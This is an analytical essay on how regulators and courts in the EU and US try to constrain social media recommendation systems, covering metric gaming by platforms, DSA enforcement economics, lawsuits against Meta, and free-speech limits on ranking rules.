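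Suppose a law caps harmful videos at 5% of a teenager's recommendations, and 10 of the 100 videos recommended to her each day are harmful. The platform could comply by replacing five of the harmful videos with harmless ones. It could also add 100 harmless videos at the bottom of the feed, where she never scrolls. The share would fall to 5%, but she would still watch the same ten harmful videos. Even with the original feed, the platform would report a share of 5% if its detector missed half of the harmful videos.

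A platform can end up complying only on paper without anyone intending it. Engineers try many changes and keep those that pass. If an imperfect detector does the counting, some of the changes they keep will be ones that happen to make it miscount. This is Goodhart's law again, with the regulator's measure as the target.

Rules that require a process can fail in a similar way, because a company can describe a risk every year without reducing it. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A company may also overestimate how well its own measures work, as the shopping site AliExpress did with its system for detecting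 and removing illegal products, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*.

### A score that limits real harm

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ask when a safety score can guarantee anything about real harm. In their model, a regulator publishes a method for scoring content and approves any feed whose average score stays within a limit. The platform then picks the most profitable feed that passes.

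Regulators can set two requirements for the score they use to measure compliance. The score shouldn't improve when the platform swaps a video for an equivalent version, such as the same video with a different thumbnail or caption. It should also place an upper limit on the amount of harmful content people see.

Scoring each version of a video separately fails the first requirement. Suppose a detector gives harmless videos 0.10 and a harmful one 0.90, and the law limits the average score across recommendations to 0.20. At most one recommendation in eight can be harmful (0.125 × 0.90 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.20). But if a new thumbnail cuts the harmful video's score to 0.10, the platform can fill the whole feed with that video and still pass.

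Burnat and Davidson's solution is to sort equivalent versions into groups and give every version the highest score in its group. The video with the new thumbnail would then score 0.90 too. With scores calculated this way, the following inequality holds whatever the platform chooses to show:

H(x) ≤ M(x)/α + η

- x is the platform's strategy, meaning how often it recommends each version of each video.
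- H(x) is the true share of recommendations that are harmful.
- M(x) is the feed's average score, using the highest score in each group.
- α is the lowest of these group scores among the groups that auditors have labelled harmful.
- η is an allowance for labelling errors, the largest share of recommendations that could have the wrong label under any strategy.

Every recommendation from a group labelled harmful adds at least α to the total score M(x), so these recommendations can make up at most M(x)/α of the feed. If some labels are wrong, the actual share of harmful recommendations can exceed this limit by at most η.

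With an average score of 0.20, an α of 0.90 and an η of 0.18, the limit is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18, or about 0.40, so a feed that passes could still be 40% harmful. Perfect labels would make η zero and reduce the limit to 22%. But if the detector gave every version in one harmful group 0.05 or less, α would be at most 0.05 and the limit at least 0.20/0.05 = 4, or 400%, so passing would not limit how much of the feed could be harmful. Burnat and Davidson would have auditors report such a group separately so that the guarantee remains useful for the rest.

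A strict legal cap would require a much better detector than this. With an α of 0.90 and perfect labels, the regulator would have to limit the average score to 0.045 to guarantee that no more than 5% of recommendations are harmful. A feed of entirely harmless videos would fail that limit if the detector gave each of them 0.05.

Auditors also cannot use an average error rate for η. Even if 99% of labels are right, a platform could recommend only videos from the other 1%, and every label in the feed would be wrong. Auditors therefore need an error limit for each version. If three people each labelled 20 versions at one a minute, the work would take an hour in total, which is manageable for one group but not for every video on TikTok.

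Burnat and Davidson tested the method on 500 invented catalogues, in which each harmful item had an original version and a disguised one. When the detector scored each version separately, a simulated platform filled its feed entirely with harmful items. When each group was given its highest score, the harmful share averaged 11.6%, and the platform's payoff, which could represent watch time, fell by 23%. With the group's average score instead, 26.6% of the feed was harmful. They also checked all 53,130 strategies in a smaller model, and none violated the inequality.

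These tests support the mathematics but don't show how the method would perform on a real platform. The catalogues had no labelling errors, and the detector gave at least one version of every harmful item a score of 0.75 or more. Another test took its groups from a public collection of hate-speech examples, but its scores were also invented. The model leaves out sampling errors, lobbying over the rules and new versions that nobody has yet grouped.

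Deciding which versions are equivalent will also be difficult. If auditors doubt that two versions are equivalent and separate them, the disguised one keeps its low score, which in one of Burnat and Davidson's examples is an α of 0.10 instead of 0.85. If auditors treat too many versions as equivalent, a platform gets no credit for choosing a milder thumbnail, even if it does less harm.

### Checks that are hard to prepare for

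Regulators can close some loopholes by using several metrics instead of one. If the law caps only the share of harmful videos a teenager sees, a platform can comply by adding harmless ones. Also capping the number of harmful videos seen each day would prevent this. The platform should have to meet each limit separately, since an average would let a good result on one hide a bad result on another. But more tests mean more false alarms, so one failure should lead to an investigation, not directly to a fine.

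A regulator can publish its scoring rules but keep the test videos and accounts secret. If 4% of a feed is harmful in a published test and 11% in a secret one, the platform has probably tuned its system to the published test. But the regulator would probably have to disclose much of any secret sample it relied on in a decision, so it should draw a new one each time. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, the DSA allows the Commission to base a decision only on objections the company has been able to comment on, and requires it to give the company access to its file, subject to limits on confidential material.

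Surveys can show whether users notice any improvement. The regulator should choose the questions and have someone other than the platform select the respondents, because a company that controls both can choose them to make itself look good. Narrow questions, such as how much of last week's viewing people regret, are more useful than questions about happiness, which ranking changes rarely affect. People may answer inaccurately, but a platform can't improve its survey results by relabelling videos.

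A long holdout experiment can test whether the ordered change caused any improvement. If the Commission ordered TikTok to stop using viewing time in its recommendations, TikTok could keep a random 1% of adults on the old feed for a year, and the Commission could compare the two groups on regret, repetition and time spent. The order would have to exempt the holdout group explicitly, and people in that group would still get a feed the Commission considers harmful. The case for including children would be much weaker, and the trial should stop early if the old feed is clearly worse.

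Some breaches leave little trace in a feed or a report, but employees know about them. Under the DSA, the Commission can interview anyone who consents, question staff during an inspection and order a company to keep documents. It can also fine a company up to 1% of turnover for supplying misleading information. These powers are more useful if an engineer can tell the regulator which documents to request without losing their job. A whistleblower may be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the regulator should check any tip against the company's records.

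Repeated audits catch breaches that a single audit would miss. If a feed breaks a rule on a quarter of days, an inspection on one random day has a 25% chance of catching it, and 12 inspections on random days have a 97% chance. When the Commission finds a breach of the duties that apply only to the largest platforms, it must require an action plan that includes an independent audit. The plan must name the auditor and set out the method and timing, so the Commission can reject a weak audit before it starts. But the company proposes the auditor, and an audit date in the plan gives it time to prepare.

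Temu, another online marketplace, has included some of these safeguards in its action plan. It has agreed to use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its steps reduce the risk of illegal products spreading, and to examine whether its recommender systems add to that risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in October 2026 and gave Temu four months to carry it out, so it is too early to judge the metrics.

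### When does a breach pay?

A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule:

p × F > g × T

Here p is the chance that the regulator catches and fines the company, F is the fine, g is the extra yearly profit from the breach, and T is the number of years the breach lasts.

Suppose a platform with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion earns an extra €1 billion a year by using a banned ranking signal. Over a four-year case, it would earn an extra €4 billion, while the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover would be €6 billion. Four years is a realistic length. AliExpress was fined 13 months after the preliminary findings in its case. If TikTok's case takes 13 months from November 2026, the decision will come in December 2027, almost four years after the Commission opened proceedings.

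The platform gains €4 billion over four years, so even the maximum fine of €6 billion deters it only if p, the probability of being fined, is above 4/6, or 67%. If the case took six years, even a certain fine would only cancel the gain. The platform can't wait for the case to expire, because the DSA's five-year limit on imposing penalties doesn't start until a continuing breach ends.

An interim order would make deterrence easier. The Commission can issue one before its final decision if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence so far points to a breach. If the order stopped the breach after one year, a platform that was caught would pay €6 billion and lose €3 billion in future gains. The chance of being caught would then need to exceed only about 44% to deter a breach. Urgency would be easier to show for a feed full of self-harm videos than for compulsive use that builds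 up over years.

Periodic penalties are daily charges for ignoring an order or a binding commitment. The wording of the cap is ambiguous. Peers gives it as 5% of annual turnover per day, but Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* gives the matching cap for national regulators as 5% of average daily turnover. Even the lower cap would allow charges of €13.7 million a day, five times the €2.7 million a day the platform gains from the breach. The platform would therefore expect to lose money by ignoring the final decision if the chance of paying that amount were above 20%. But unless the Commission has issued an interim order, the charges do nothing about the €4 billion the platform has already made.

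Binding commitments can weaken deterrence further. A platform could use the banned signal throughout the investigation and wait until just before the decision to offer to stop. If the Commission accepted and closed the case without a fine, the platform would keep the whole €4 billion. The Commission shouldn't refuse all commitments, because accepting them early gets users a better feed sooner. But it could make late offers less attractive by continuing to pursue a fine for past conduct.

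### The fines so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA, totalling €870 million, but none was for ranking posts or videos by engagement.

| Company | Date | Fine | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Verification badges, advert archive and researchers' access to data | X is challenging the decision in court |
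| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Assessment of risks from illegal products | The Commission accepted an action plan |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products | AliExpress said it plans to appeal |

*EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that AliExpress called the penalty "disproportionate". The fine was about 0.45% of the 2025 revenue of its parent company, Alibaba, which Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine* puts at €122 billion. If the 6% cap on fines applies to Alibaba's whole revenue, the maximum was €7.3 billion, more than 13 times the actual fine.

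At the same 0.45%, the platform in the example would pay about €450 million. A four-year breach that brought in more than about €113 million a year would then be profitable even if the fine were certain. It is unknown whether AliExpress profited from its breach, because nobody has published what it gained. Redesigning a service and losing users' trust also cost money, and these costs may worry managers more than the fine.

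Court challenges add uncertainty. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government has applied to support X's attempt to have the decision annulled. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The DSA requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach when it sets a fine, but doesn't list the company's gain. A legislature could add it. The gain is usually hard to estimate, but a holdout experiment that recorded revenue as well as harm could supply much of the evidence. If users on the old feed each brought in €2 a year more than those on the new one, a platform with 200 million users would have been earning about €400 million a year from the breach.

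## Can lawsuits change a ranking system where no agency has the power?

No American agency has clear power to decide how social media platforms rank posts, so users and state attorneys general have gone to court. The verdicts, orders and settlements of 2026 could cost Meta almost $19 billion. They have produced new default settings, warnings and limits on use. But when New Mexico asked a judge to change Meta's algorithms, he refused, even though he had found that the algorithms harmed teenagers.

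### Three legal theories

| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove | Usual plaintiff | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | The company designed its product without reasonable care, and this injured the plaintiff | An injured user or their family | Damages |
| Consumer deception | The company misled people about its product | A state attorney general | Civil penalties and an order to stop the deception |
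| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, such as public health | A state or local government | An order to abate (end or reduce) the harm |

Suppose the teenager whose feed is full of weight-loss videos developed an eating disorder and sued Instagram for negligence. Meta's internal study would help her show that the company knew of a risk, but not that Instagram caused her illness.

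A state suing for deception would avoid much of that difficulty, because it would only need to show that Meta had misled people about the risk. But Meta could comply by describing the risk honestly and leaving the feed unchanged. A public nuisance claim gives a judge the most scope to order a redesign. In New Mexico, any public officer or private citizen can sue to abate a public nuisance, though a private person seeking damages generally has to show an injury that the rest of the public did not suffer.

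### Section 230 and recommendations

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It blocks a claim that Instagram should have deleted a user's video, but not every claim about features the company designed itself. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that showed the user's speed, because the claim concerned the app's design.

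Recommendations are harder to classify because the company designs the ranking system, but other people make the posts it ranks. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who accidentally hanged herself after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect the company from claims about it.

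Other federal appeals courts disagree. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), courts in New York and Virginia treated ranking as part of publishing other people's posts and rejected the claims. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in 2023 but didn't settle the question. The same complaint about a recommendation could therefore go to trial in Philadelphia but fail in New York.

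*Anderson* also has a drawback for plaintiffs. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, Section 230 no longer protects it, but the First Amendment may.

States have responded by suing over what companies did and said. The New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) says its case is about Meta's conduct, "not content moderation". Fortune (2026) reports that the other states' lawsuit also focused on product design, business practices and alleged misrepresentations. In the federal court hearing that lawsuit, at least, it was easier to sue Meta for misleading people about its algorithm than for the algorithm itself. In 2024 the judge threw out some of the states' claims but found that much of their consumer-protection case could proceed, according to the order published by FindLaw. A year earlier, in related private lawsuits, the same judge had held that Section 230 barred product-defect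 claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement.

### The $6 million verdict in Los Angeles

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child. The jury found the companies liable for harming her health by designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). It was the first time a jury had penalised a social media company for injuring a minor in this way, according to *A Landmark Tech Ruling and What Lies Ahead* (Calvert, 2026).

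In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube did too.

An award of damages doesn't oblige a company to change its ranking. Even if Meta had to pay all $6 million, it would take 10,000 such awards to equal its 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The threat of further lawsuits matters more than any single award. If a platform expects 500 similar claims and a 40% chance of losing each, its expected bill is $1.2 billion (500 × 0.4 × $6 million). A company that cared only about money would redesign its feed if doing so cost less. Its engineers would still have to guess whether a future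 jury would object most to the ranking, autoplay or notifications.

### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won twice in 2026. In March a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The jurors had to count the people under 18 who used a platform but would have stayed away if they had been properly informed. They found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

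Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. His ruling of 6 August, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), found that Facebook and Instagram were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. Some of the evidence concerned ranking directly, including a 2023 Meta presentation with the line "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". According to an internal document from 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.

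The evidence that social media harmed teenagers' mental health was less specific. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He adjusted only for the other causes recorded in his survey data, so unrecorded causes could have distorted the figure. It also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms or their ranking. The experiments that found ranking changes had no effect on general wellbeing don't contradict his estimate, because they studied adults and most compared one feed with another, not with no social media.

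Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could give safety, wellbeing or education more weight in its ranking, ask users more often what they valued, and measure value over longer periods. The judge accepted that Meta had other ways to rank posts but didn't order it to use any of them.

| Request or measure | Decision | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending under-18s' accounts to adults they aren't connected to | Ordered | Directly limits recommendations of accounts |
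| Cap under-18s' use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month combined | Ordered | None |
| Stop most push notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours | Ordered | None |
| Hide like counts from under-18s unless a parent agrees | Ordered | None directly |
| Explain risks to new under-18 users, including rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm | Ordered | Only if users act on the advice |
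| Change the design of the algorithms | Refused | None |

The cap of 90 hours a month works out at about three hours a day. Among New Mexico teenagers, the top 1% of Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or 145 hours a month, so the cap would cut their time by more than a third. A teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps wouldn't reach it. The cap is easy to check and limits heavy use whatever the cause, but Meta could still fill the 90 hours with the most engaging posts it can find.

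### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". It said they would also interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, and the judge compared this interference to putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution. The court added that the requests would probably violate both the First Amendment and Section 230 because they would change how the platforms display other people's posts.

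Citing *Anderson* among other cases, the judge held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from a claim about its own design, but he thought that ordering a different algorithm would probably violate the statute. The two conclusions can be reconciled, because a court can hold a company responsible for harm and still look for another way to reduce it. But a state can now prove that a ranking system is harmful and get rules about notifications instead of a change to the ranking.

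The judge was also reluctant to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations at Meta when its competitors use them too. He thought a restriction on Meta alone could damage the company unreasonably, and that industry-wide rules should come from legislatures or the executive.

A better-prepared plaintiff could fix the vagueness. Meta's housing-advert settlement, for instance, set a formula, a limit and dates for meeting it. A state could ask a court to require that no more than a set percentage of teenagers report losing sleep because of the app, and leave the method to Meta. That might also ease the free-speech problem, since the order wouldn't mention any kind of post. The order wouldn't reduce the competitive disadvantage, though, and Meta would argue that many other things keep teenagers awake.

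Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating harm, on top of the jury's $375 million. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes that investors seemed unconcerned by the total of $942 million, which is about six days of Meta's 2025 profit.

Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects to states using public nuisance law to make judges redesign services built around speech. The refusal to change the algorithms addresses much of this objection, but the time limit and the hidden like counts are still design changes that no legislature approved. The measures may also be difficult to carry out, because many depend on knowing who is under 18, and a law professor told PBS that checking ages while protecting privacy is possible but "not easy".

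### Meta's settlement with 47 states

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). The deal came in the second week of a trial brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas raised the potential total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). TikTok has settled with Alabama for $100 million.

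One of Meta's commitments is to hide like and reaction counts from teenagers by default, according to Lawfare. This doesn't change which posts teenagers see, since Meta can still use likes to rank posts. Lawfare argues that states shouldn't use a settlement to obtain a restriction that a court has already blocked in a California law.

The settlement also makes it less likely that Meta will be the only company with these restrictions. About 30% of the money, roughly $5 billion, is payable only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching rules, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. This gives the states a large financial reason to press Meta's rivals for the same changes.

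New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement didn't go as far as his state's court order. He pointed to the order's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors and its stronger safeguards against adults who target them. But the settlement has better supervision than the order, which didn't include the monitor New Mexico had asked for. The California Attorney General's office says Meta will take on an independent auditor with extensive access to information, who can raise concerns directly with the attorneys general.

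### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch case shows what a court can do when a statute already covers the feed. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, as the DSA requires, but returned users to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam through a procedure for urgent cases.

On 2 October 2025, the court ruled that this reset undermined users' freedom of choice and broke the DSA. It gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to find and to keep a user's choice until the user changed it. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the European Commission, not national courts, should handle such questions.

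The Dutch ruling applied only to users in the Netherlands and left the profiled feed as the default, and the maximum penalty was less than an hour of Meta's profit. But the order was clear enough that anyone with a phone could check whether Meta had complied. The Dutch judge was enforcing European legislation that already required a choice of feed, whereas the New Mexico judge would have had to write a ranking rule himself.

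### Courts compared with agencies

American courts have been about as fast as the Commission. New Mexico's case took two years and eight months from complaint to final judgment. By early December 2026, the Commission's case against TikTok had already lasted slightly longer without a decision. But appeals can delay the results. Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico jury's verdict, according to News From The States. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year term of the judge's order doesn't run during an appeal.

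Lawsuits are good at exposing what companies know. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal Meta research obtained through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. But judges and jurors have to learn how ranking works from experts the two sides hire, and they move on when the case ends. An agency can keep its engineers and apply what they learned from TikTok to a case against Instagram.

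Courts also produce inconsistent rules. A 16-year-old in Las Cruces, New Mexico, will have a 90-hour limit under the judge's order, but the order doesn't cover a friend less than an hour away in El Paso, Texas. An agency with national powers could set one limit for both. But several courts can try different remedies at once, and a regulator could learn from the results if someone measured them.

Courts are weakest at supervising a system that changes constantly. New Mexico's order requires Meta to report only twice a year, though it also stops Meta from weakening its protections for teenagers without the state's agreement or the court's permission. If the state suspects a breach, it has to gather evidence and return to the judge, who may appoint a monitor or special master for any requirement that keeps causing disputes.

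## Can a government set ranking rules without violating free expression?

On 5 August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, let California enforce its limits on personalised feeds for minors, in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The next day, the judge in New Mexico refused to order Meta to change its algorithms, partly because he thought such an order would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because California restricts the data a platform can use, whereas New Mexico wanted a court to redesign the ranking. In the United States and Europe, a ranking rule is easier to defend if officials can apply it without judging what people's posts say.

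### Is a feed like a newspaper?

A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and a government that made that decision instead would be censoring the paper. Platforms argue that ranking is the same kind of judgement. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, compares platforms to editors and parade organisers in its *Complaint* (2024) against SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds.

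In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Hurley* (1995), it held that Massachusetts couldn't force a parade's organisers to include a group whose message they didn't want to convey. The candidate and the group could still speak elsewhere, but the state had overridden someone else's choice of what to present. A ranking rule is comparable because only one post can be at the top of a feed, so a platform ordered to promote one post has to demote another.

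A government that can reduce the spread of harmful content can also use that power against dissent. Suppose a law required platforms to limit the reach of "divisive" posts and let a government agency decide which posts qualified. The agency could easily classify videos of an anti-government protest as divisive. The videos would stay online, so ministers could deny censoring anything, but hardly anyone would see them. China's rules on "mainstream values" already give officials this kind of influence. In a democracy, the next government would inherit a power like this.

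The main reply is that a ranking rule needn't concern what anyone says. A ban on ranking by viewing time and a duty to offer a chronological feed both apply equally to protest videos and guitar lessons. Another reply is that most feeds aren't much like newspapers, because a recommender predicts what each user will click on, while an editor reads the stories. As EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026) puts it, these systems "evaluate users, not messages".

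### What the Supreme Court left open

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited large platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. The court didn't decide whether either law was valid. According to *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024), it told the lower courts to examine all the services the laws covered, and orders blocking both laws stayed in place.

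The majority did explain that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they apply their content standards to their main feeds, for example by removing or demoting hate speech. But in a footnote it declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the question of whether such feeds are expression.

Lawyers disagree about how much this protects. Sieff and colleagues, who work for a law firm, conclude that platforms have a right to select and arrange posts even when they use algorithms to do it. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that the court's reasoning covers only choices that enforce a platform's content guidelines. The broader reading goes further than the court did, because the court left open in the footnote whether feeds based on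 behaviour are protected.

### Three levels of scrutiny

An American court first asks whether a rule restricts expression. If it doesn't, the government usually needs only a reasonable basis for the rule. If it does, the test depends on whether the rule singles out speech because of its content. All three possibilities (no restriction, a content-neutral restriction and a content-based one) have come up in the litigation over SB 976.

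| What the rule restricts | What the government must show | Example from SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| No expression | A reasonable basis | Limits on personalised feeds, in Davila's preliminary view |
| Expression, whatever its content | Intermediate scrutiny: an important aim, and a rule not substantially broader than necessary | Private accounts for minors by default, which survived |
| Expression because of its content | Strict scrutiny: a compelling aim, and the least restrictive way to achieve it | Hidden like counts for minors, which failed |

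The last two results come from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) explained that the rule on like counts depended on what the platform was saying, because a platform could show a minor a post but not how many people had liked it. That rule failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The rule on private accounts limited who could see a minor's posts, regardless of their content, so it faced an easier test and passed.

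The limits on feeds also survived that appeal, but Nelson did not hold that they were constitutional. Both kinds of challenge that NetChoice made failed for lack of information. An "as-applied" challenge concerns particular companies, and the court would have to examine each one's algorithm, so the companies themselves needed to take part.

NetChoice brought a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its valid ones. If a challenger proves that a law covering 1,000 websites violates the rights of five, the court still doesn't know whether it violates the rights of the other 995. Nelson wondered whether this law might reach ESPN, chess.com or Airbnb.

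He did suggest, for the next case, that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely the First Amendment is to protect it. In his view, one that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive".

### Davila's ruling that a feed is a mirror

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) notes that the Ninth Circuit had made Meta's participation necessary. Each company told Davila that its feed conveyed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting.

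Davila wasn't persuaded, and called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that removing hate speech expresses a platform's moral judgement, whereas recommending cat videos doesn't mean its executives think cats are good.

The companies also argued that their employees had made an expressive choice by setting engagement as the algorithm's goal. Davila held that they hadn't shown that the choice was expressive. If higher courts agree, a law restricting engagement as a ranking objective wouldn't have to pass either of the harder tests.

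His reasoning depends on separating personalisation from content moderation, which the companies said was impossible. Davila pointed out that moderation mostly happens first, when the system filters out banned posts, and that SB 976 doesn't restrict it. Companies also judge quality later in the process, as YouTube did when it demoted "trashy" videos. SB 976 doesn't prevent that either, provided the judgement doesn't depend on who is watching.

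A system that detected a particular teenager lingering on weight-loss videos and showed her fewer of them would be harder to classify. A feed ranked by engagement mirrors a user's behaviour, but this one would apply the company's view of what is good for her. A company that wants First Amendment protection now has a reason to build more of its own values into its ranking, or at least to tell judges that it has.

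In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) criticises the ruling as a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answers that minors can still search for anything on the platform. Searching works for a teenager who knows what to look for, but not for one who would have discovered a new interest through the feed.

The ruling could also help platforms in other cases. Davila agreed with California that these feeds act as "dumb pipes" for other people's speech. A company sued for recommending a dangerous video could quote him to argue that Section 230 protects it. The appeals court in *Anderson v. TikTok* took the opposite view, that a recommendation is the platform's own speech. *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (Calvert, 2026) says lower courts are still working out how these questions fit together.

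Davila stressed that his ruling was preliminary and that more facts could change the result. Later in August he refused to block the law during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block it, and California filed its response in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

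### New York's law and California's newer one

New York issued its final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. NetChoice sued on 23 November, arguing that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults who want a personalised feed will have to give up some privacy to prove their age (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). The rules require platforms to offer an age check that doesn't need a government ID and limit what companies can do with information from age checks.

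The argument about adults may be the stronger one because it concerns their access to other people's posts, and so could succeed even if a court decided that the feed wasn't the platform's own speech. NetChoice may again have trouble representing its members, although courts in New York don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

California has passed a second law, which limits personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s from January 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*. The companies argue that it overrides parents' choices and the platforms' editorial discretion, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

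### The European test

European courts spend less time on whether a feed counts as speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect the freedom to receive information as well as to share it. Governments can limit that freedom if the limit passes several tests:

- **Lawful:** the law is clear enough for people to foresee what it requires.
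- **Legitimate:** the limit serves a recognised aim, such as protecting health or other people's rights.
- **Necessary:** no milder measure would work as well.
- **Proportionate:** the benefit justifies the burden on expression.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this approach to automated filters in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). EU copyright law in effect required large platforms to scan uploads for infringing material. The court upheld the rule because it included safeguards for lawful posts, but warned that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it couldn't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A ranking rule would probably be easier to justify because it doesn't remove anything. Still, a classifier that demoted advice on recovering from an eating disorder along with posts promoting eating disorders would raise the same concern.

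Article 34 of the DSA lists damage to freedom of expression among the risks that platforms must assess, and Article 35 requires them to consider fundamental rights when they choose remedies. A platform that hid every video about sadness to reduce rabbit holes could therefore create another risk that it must assess under the DSA.

The Commission's demand that TikTok stop using viewing time has a legitimate aim, the protection of health. The burden is modest, since every video would stay online and users could still search for it. Necessity is harder to judge, because TikTok could argue that a working "not interested" button would be a milder remedy, at least for adults. The Commission's best answer is that TikTok has had years to make its controls work and, in the Commission's preliminary view, hasn't done so.

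The Commission's case is weakest on lawfulness, because Article 35 gave TikTok little warning that the Commission would make this demand. The KIDS Act's rule on engagement signals would largely remove that objection where users are minors.

This test allows rules that American courts would probably strike down. Under Ofcom's codes, for instance, platforms should keep content that promotes self-harm out of children's recommendations. A similar American rule would face strict scrutiny because it restricts content by subject. The European test is more flexible but less predictable, and its protection for dissent depends on independent judges. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1976 that Article 10 covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", so a rule against merely divisive posts should be hard to justify.

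### Daphne Keller on amplification

Daphne Keller, a platform-law scholar at Stanford and a former Google lawyer, argues in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that regulating how far posts spread, instead of whether people can publish them, doesn't avoid free-speech problems the way many politicians had hoped. Her reason is that American courts judge a law that burdens speech for its content by the same standard as a law that bans it.

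*United States v. Playboy* (2000), a case about cable television, illustrates her point. A federal law required cable operators to fully block the signal of sexual channels for non-subscribers, and most complied by showing those channels only at night. The programmes remained legal, but nobody in the areas those operators served could watch them for two-thirds of the day. The Supreme Court struck the law down.

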